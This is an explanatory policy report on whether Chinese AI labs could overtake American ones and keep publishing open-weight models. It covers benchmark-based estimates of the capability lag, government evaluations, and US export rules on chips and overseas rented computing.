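# Chinese AI labs, the race for the lead and the future of open-weight models

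## Open weights, closed models and the two risks

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through a service from its developer or a partner, either as a chatbot or through an API, which lets other software use a model running on someone else's servers. In late 2026 American companies make the strongest models and keep them closed, while Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. This raises two worries. One is that Chinese labs will take the lead from American ones, and the other is that developers will stop publishing the weights of their best models. People often discuss the two together, but they have different causes, and either can come true without the other.

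### What a download allows

A downloaded language model consists of very large files and a comparatively small program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone with the files and the necessary hardware can run the model without connecting to its developer. The most obvious benefit is privacy. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that firms can adapt and deploy such models while keeping control of their own data. For example, a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server can run the model on its own computers.

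Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at, for example, legal drafting or a language its developer neglected. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example), but they decide which changes to allow. Nobody controls changes to a downloaded copy, and having the weights makes it far easier to train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

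Anyone who downloads a model can also keep it for good. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of frontier models, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The user therefore has a version that nobody else can alter or retire, and the developer cannot fix its flaws. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, notes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online.

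Open-weight models are free to download, but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Many users therefore rent access from a hosting company, and on a given day their experience may be much like using a closed model. But any number of hosts can offer the same weights, so a user who dislikes one can move to another or buy the hardware.

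### Why open-weight is not open-source

Developers and newspapers routinely call these models "open source". Even People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), which praises them, explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, sets a stricter standard in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It requires developers to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and a detailed account of the training data, including the data itself where they can legally share it. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because components were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive.

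Licences vary too. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published its Kimi K2 in July 2025 under terms that require products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

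A company or government that has only a Chinese model's published weights can keep using and adapting the model whatever happens in China. But it cannot repeat the training, so it has only part of what it would need to build a successor.

### Size, compute and distillation

A model's size is its number of parameters, or individual weights. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba trained its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

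A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, or piece of text. R1, from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Only the active parameters count in the rule of thumb, so R1 needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, although the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion in memory. Meinhardt and colleagues link the design's popularity among Chinese developers to American export controls, which limit the chips they can buy.

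Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate R1's reasoning. A lab can also distill a competitor's closed model through its API, which is why the technique figures in disputes between American and Chinese companies.

### How Chinese labs became the main suppliers

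Open weights began as a largely American practice. Hugging Face's model hub started in 2019 as a way to distribute Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and until late 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of its downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. These models were small, averaging 217 million parameters, and people mostly used them to classify and search text. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, developers wanted to build their own chatbots. OpenAI kept the model behind ChatGPT closed, so they turned to Meta's Llama, published in 2023. Many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama or copied its architecture.

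The open models of that time were far behind. Cloutier and colleagues scored old models on the tests of their day, setting the best result on each test to 100. Llama 2, from the summer of 2023, averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. (Every model in this paragraph and the next is now obsolete.) The French company Mistral then led among open models for a while. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, put the European share of new derivative models (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) at 58% in January 2024. Meta regained the lead with Llama 3 that spring, and in July 2024 the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, became the first open model to close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

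DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, and on Cloutier and colleagues' scale it came within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell it. Soon afterwards, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before on the American stock market.

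How much people used R1 is disputed. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". Yet Lambert and Brand found that V3 and R1 together accounted for up to 75.6% of the text that leading open models processed in June 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because OpenRouter counts tokens, not their economic value. Longpre and colleagues also think its user base is too limited to represent the whole market. R1's clearest effect was on other developers. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in July.

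Meta's troubles also helped the Chinese labs. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed, and Meta's share of open-model text on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% that January to zero by August. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open language models passed those of American ones at about the same time. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones.

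Download figures are somewhat unreliable because automated software inflates them, especially for small models. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, supplied most of the Chinese total. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and included image and other models. They found a much narrower Chinese lead, 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%, for models created in the year to August 2025. Chinese models also led open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single model family, with a 60.5% share, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

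By mid-2026 the strongest and most popular open models were Chinese. DeepSeek published V4 in April, after reportedly giving Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. In July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

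The main developers in the two countries, and what they publish:

- OpenAI (US): keeps its main GPT models closed; published two smaller ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.
- Anthropic (US): Claude, closed; no weights.
- Google (US): Gemini, closed; weights of the smaller Gemma models.
- Meta (US): weights of the Llama family, up to Llama 4.
- Nvidia (US): weights of the Nemotron family.
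- Allen Institute for AI (US): OLMo, with data and code as well as weights.
- DeepSeek (China): weights of its flagship models, V4 included.
- Alibaba (China): weights of Qwen models in many sizes; some of the largest closed.
- Moonshot AI (China): weights of the Kimi models, up to K3.1 Pro in November 2026.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (China): weights of most GLM models; GLM-5-Turbo closed.
- MiniMax (China): weights of its M series.
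- Baidu (China): weights of Ernie 4.5, after years of closed models.
- ByteDance (China): top models closed.

### Two risks, four combinations

Risk A is that Chinese labs come to lead, meaning that they have the most capable released model across a broad range of tasks for longer than a few weeks. This is different from having the most users. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* points out that Chinese models have caught up in adoption while generally trailing the best American ones. Winning a single test doesn't count as leading either. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its launch, K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend coding (the visible part of websites and apps), the first Chinese model to do so. K3 placed third overall, which is a better guide to whether it leads.

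Risk B is that developers release the weights of fewer of their strongest models. This has largely happened already at the leading American labs, which do not offer their best models for download and, according to Webster, keep even their less advanced ones closed. The remaining risk therefore depends mainly on decisions that Chinese companies and the Chinese government have yet to make.

If neither risk comes true, the world stays roughly as it was in December 2026. The best models are available only to customers of a few American companies, in the countries those companies serve and on terms the US government can tighten. Everyone else can download open-weight models that are slightly behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

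In the case of B without A, American labs keep the lead but Chinese labs stop publishing weights. The same customers would still get the best models, but the next-best models would also be available only through APIs. Anyone who cannot send data to an outside server, or whom the providers will not serve, would have to use the last weights released, which would fall further behind with every new closed release. American companies would also no longer face their cheapest competitors. This looked close in April 2026, when ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported closed releases from both Alibaba and Z.ai and attributed them to the need to make money. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai itself then published strong open-weight models within months, so the prediction was at best premature.

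If a Chinese lab takes the lead and releases its best model's weights (A without B), access is the widest of the four cases. Anyone able to pay for the hardware could run the world's best model, including American competitors and criminals, and no one could switch it off. American companies already build on Chinese weights. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* reports that the coding start-up Cursor based its Composer 2 partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The lab's lead would also be narrow, because rivals could examine the model in detail the day it was released, though the lab would keep its training methods and its head start on the next model.

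In the remaining case, Chinese labs lead and withhold their weights. Users elsewhere could then get the best models only through Chinese services, and only if the companies offered them abroad and Beijing allowed it. Hsu, in *China's AI Has Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, cites reports that Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some of the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

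The two risks are separate claims but probably not independent. Publishing weights suits a lab that is behind because it brings prestige and attention that a small or trailing company could not otherwise get, though, as Thorbecke notes, it does little to pay for training. A lab with the best model needs the attention less and could charge more for access. On that reasoning, A would make B more likely, so the last combination deserves more than the one-in-four weight that a simple count would give it. Hsu goes further and holds that China's generosity with its models was always temporary. Forecasts of when it will end have a poor record so far. Observers have been predicting a forced closure since R1 appeared in January 2025, and Chinese labs have kept publishing weights.

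## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The more careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates run from a couple of weeks to more than a year. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the gap, because strong Chinese models come out at irregular intervals and each one shifts it. But much of the spread comes from which tests people count and how they convert a difference in scores into time.

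### How an index combines many tests

A single test stops being useful once all the leading models score close to 100%, so evaluators combine many tests into an index. But different models have usually taken different tests. Psychologists have the same problem with students who sit different exams, and many AI evaluators have borrowed their solution, item response theory. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

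The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses the simplest version. If a model has ability a and a task has difficulty d, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model therefore has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on anything easier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark and how steeply scores rise with ability. The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

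### Turning points into months

Evaluators usually convert score gaps into months, because few people can picture a gap of 8 points. One way is to take the best Chinese model's score and find the last date when the best American model scored no higher. Epoch AI did this for each day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

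Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag compares open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May. Over that period, the best open model averaged 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China with America. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and about 7 points. That three-month lag is much shorter than the seven months between Chinese and American models over nearly the same years, partly because Meta's Llama, an American family, was often the best open model.

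The other way to convert the gap into months is to divide it by the rate at which the highest ECI score rises. According to Epoch AI, that score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months of progress, compared with four months by the first method, which also uses Epoch's figures.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are uncertain, so for the May estimate Epoch recalculated the index many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors the open model, which can count as level even when it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's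 central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

The speed of progress at the frontier explains most of the rest. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose 11.7 points in eight and a half months, or about 16.5 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes 5.8 months, close to the six months Epoch gets with its stricter rule.

The two methods also behave differently between releases, because the frontier moves in jumps. The table below shows the results of both for the ECI scores of 1 September 2026. The slope column assumes 14 points a year, and the look-back column uses central scores with no allowance for near-ties.

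| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Points behind | Months behind, by slope | Months behind, by looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 7.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 10.7 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

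When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the lag by slope jumped by almost three months in three days, while the lag by looking back hardly moved. Over the summer, no American model overtook Fable 5 and no Chinese model overtook K3, so the lag by slope stood still while the lag by looking back grew by a day every day. The two methods agreed on the day K3 launched. The lag by looking back is at its lowest on the day of such a launch, so the figures that circulate just after a big Chinese release are nearly always flattering to Chinese labs.

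Model scores change as new test results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were 7.8 points apart in Epoch's May data and 10.7 points apart in September, although neither model had changed. I would not give much weight to a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag.

Scaling01 used a preliminary score for K3 to estimate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months from trend lines fitted to each country's best models. Scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's American level. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. A new kind of model or a change in chip supply could easily upset this forecast.

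### What the US government found

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

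DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate because they come from different tests. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

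An American agency has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI took sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the setup. The ECI also supports CAISI's conclusion. Epoch's September data give V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150, which implies that V4 Pro lags by more than eight months. Epoch's shorter average lag is for the best open model available on each day, which in late April was Kimi K2.6, not V4 Pro.

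A newer CAISI evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so about four months behind. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The fall from eight months to six may mean that Chinese labs gained ground in the spring, or only that Z.ai's model was better than DeepSeek's.

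### Arena and Artificial Analysis

The gap looks smaller on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, the latest figure in the series.

A percentage is an awkward unit here because the ratings have no natural zero. With the top models rated around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead in popularity. It is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard tasks, since most voters ask for things that several models do well, and they cannot easily check a difficult proof or a long program.

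In July, Kimi K3 took first place in front-end coding on Arena and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A day later, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

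The other main evidence for this view was K3's third place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where it scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a scale of 0 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scaling01 converted K3's score into a lag of about a month and a half, or 2.9 months using fitted trends. This is well below the ECI figure for K3 because Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and weights itself, and scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight in July. Scaling01 therefore treats the index as a guide to everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. That seems right to me, although someone choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about everyday usefulness.

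Artificial Analysis also replaces tests several times a year, so scores from different versions can't be compared. On 30 April 2026, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored Kimi K2.6 at 54 points and GPT-5.5 at 60. In June, on version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 43 and 55, which doubled the gap from 6 points to 12.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest Chinese flagship, in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 5 of the index, whose current release, 5.0.1, has nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

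By early December K3.1 Pro stood at 46 or 47, apparently on the new version, and had at times ranked fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That seems to leave out Fable 5.2, which would be 18 or 19 points ahead. Fable 5.2 accounts for about seven points of the increase in the gap from 3 points to 18 in six weeks, and the rest reflects some mixture of different tests and other new models, so the whole increase should not be read as growth in the American lead. Version 5 is also too recent to convert its points into months with much confidence.

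The same article also gives a more direct measure of the lag in time. On the Progress Index, a tracker launched in late October, K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, or about three months. Like K3's 4.4 months in July, this figure reflects a Chinese lab's position just after a major release.

No Chinese model has led the broad indexes. Every model that topped the ECI from 2023 to September 2026 was American, and CAISI has not found a Chinese model at the frontier. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was third in July and K3.1 Pro was behind Opus 5.5 in October. Arena's text ranking comes closest to an exception, with K3 tied with one American model. In December, Qian noted in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind.

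### Tuned tests, uneven skills and unreleased models

A lab can raise its scores on public tests by training on similar problems, without making its model much better at anything else. Epoch warns that its estimates may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder at the public benchmarks. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and noted that the model's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the Chinese trend line.

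Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got a slightly higher result, 67.2%, which supports Moonshot's figure. It is still uncertain how far a good score on a public coding test carries over to unfamiliar work, and private tests are the best available check. Artificial Analysis has been adding some, and in version 4.3 it replaced a banking test with one on business workflows whose questions are private.

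A developer also decides which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and that none of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

The gap also varies widely between skills, which an average doesn't show. K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But in Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

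The gap was especially wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American government institutes. In the first, models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. The most capable American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The second was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't prove that K3 could break into a well-run company, though a model that is months behind in cybersecurity can still be dangerous.

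Public comparisons also leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a limited group of organisations. Scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, which no generally available model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro later that month. Anthropic's employees had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February. If this was the same version, the company had that level of capability about two months before the public did. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, so the gap between the labs could be larger or smaller than the public one. I think it is more likely to be larger, because American labs have been openly restricting their strongest models on safety grounds.

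Capability scores also leave out cost, and the Chinese cost advantage shrinks near the frontier. In July a task on the Intelligence Index cost an average of $0.04 with V4 Pro and $0.32 with GLM-5.2, but $0.94 with K3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher than K3, cost $1.04. Someone who needs the best Chinese model therefore saves only about 10% per task, despite Chinese models' reputation for being cheap.

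### What several months are worth

A given lag matters more when the frontier is moving faster. The evaluator METR tracks the frontier's speed using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

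At that pace, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind would have a time horizon 3.8 times shorter. The best public models in METR's November report had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, or more than three working days. A model seven months behind would manage about 7 hours, or one working day, and a model four months behind about 12 hours. These figures are converted from an average lag, not measured on any Chinese model, and the lag on software tasks may differ from the lag on the ECI.

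People can disagree about whether the gap is large because it can be expressed as seven months or as a factor of almost four. Seven months is a short wait for a company that needs a model to summarise documents, and last spring's model may do the job well enough. For two labs competing to automate AI research, or a government worried about cyberattacks, a factor of almost four is a big difference. If progress speeds up further, the same lag in months will amount to a larger factor.

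## How chips, rented computing and distillation limit Chinese labs

A Chinese lab needs thousands of advanced chips to build a new flagship model, and it can install them in China or rent them abroad. It also needs training data, some of which may come from American models. The US government restricts the chips, and American labs try to stop competitors from copying their models' answers. Both limits tightened in the autumn of 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November, describes delays at Z.ai and possible longer delays at Moonshot.

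### Pretraining and post-training

Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and general ability. In post-training, the lab trains it on examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems or completing tasks. Pretraining a flagship model takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Post-training depends more on good data, which a lab can get cheaply by collecting a stronger model's answers.

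The American limits take effect at different times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Blocking distillation hurts labs sooner, because it affects the post-training of the models they release between flagship models. Restricting rented computing mainly affects the big pretraining runs for the flagships.

### The difference in compute

The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). That is only about two and a half times the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. As of 20 October 2026, Epoch AI had not estimated any released Chinese model at 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

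The leading American labs rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25 times the figure for the largest Chinese models more than a year later, and the newest American models may have used more than Grok 4.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. As a rough estimate, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need about 6,400 H100s for three months. Training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 160,000. A lab also has to buy or rent chips for experiments, post-training and serving its users.

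ChinaTalk points out that FLOP counts make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because labs that are short of computing often use mixture-of-experts designs. For example, the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active for each token. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need 25 times as much. But American labs also use mixture-of-experts designs, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, so the designs are unlikely to explain most of the difference in FLOP counts between the countries.

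### Chips inside China

Companies have needed a US licence to ship H100s to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, relaxed its policy on some comparable chips in January 2026. It now reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

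The conditions are fairly strict. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Shipments of each product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). That limit will stop rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

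The new policy doesn't seem to have solved the shortage. Ten months after the policy began, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the computing capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had a policy to defend and the figure is now old, but it indicates the rough scale of production. Even if each chip did much less work than an H100, 200,000 would be far more than a single training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP requires.

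But many companies have to share Huawei's chips, and they need them to run models as well as to train them. Training is also more demanding, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one failure can halt the whole run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. A chip that is good enough for answering users' questions may therefore be a poor choice for pretraining.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He said Huawei was building systems around its Ascend chips with several developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, which gave Huawei early access to its V4 model.

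### How renting abroad became normal

For years, most of the industry thought a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. It reaffirmed that advice in 2014.

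In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then moved from China to its neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

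In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. This requirement covered a Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, but it was less clear whether it covered a Singaporean company that rented chips to the lab.

Triolo said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on rented overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

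### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed most of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such rules bind companies immediately, while the agency still accepts comments. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The chip supplier or data-centre operator needs the licence, not the Chinese customer. Under the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or is expected to provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to restricted companies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau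 or in a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Iran and North Korea (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If an operator in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

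TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 given by The Business Times. On the same assumptions as before, those chips would need just over two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic, which some labs use for much of their training, could cut this to about one year. Below the threshold, a lab could still fine-tune models or train small ones, but pretraining a competitive flagship would be too slow.

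Splitting the work between several sites wouldn't help much. The rule adds up the computing provided by "linked" data centres, meaning those whose connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Sites training a model together would need such connections because they would have to exchange data constantly. It is less clear whether an operator must also add up the computing it provides to separate Chinese customers. If so, a data centre could need a licence to serve a dozen small clients, even if none of them could train a flagship model on its share.

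A supplier also needs a licence when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The supplier must therefore learn about the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the matter before going ahead.

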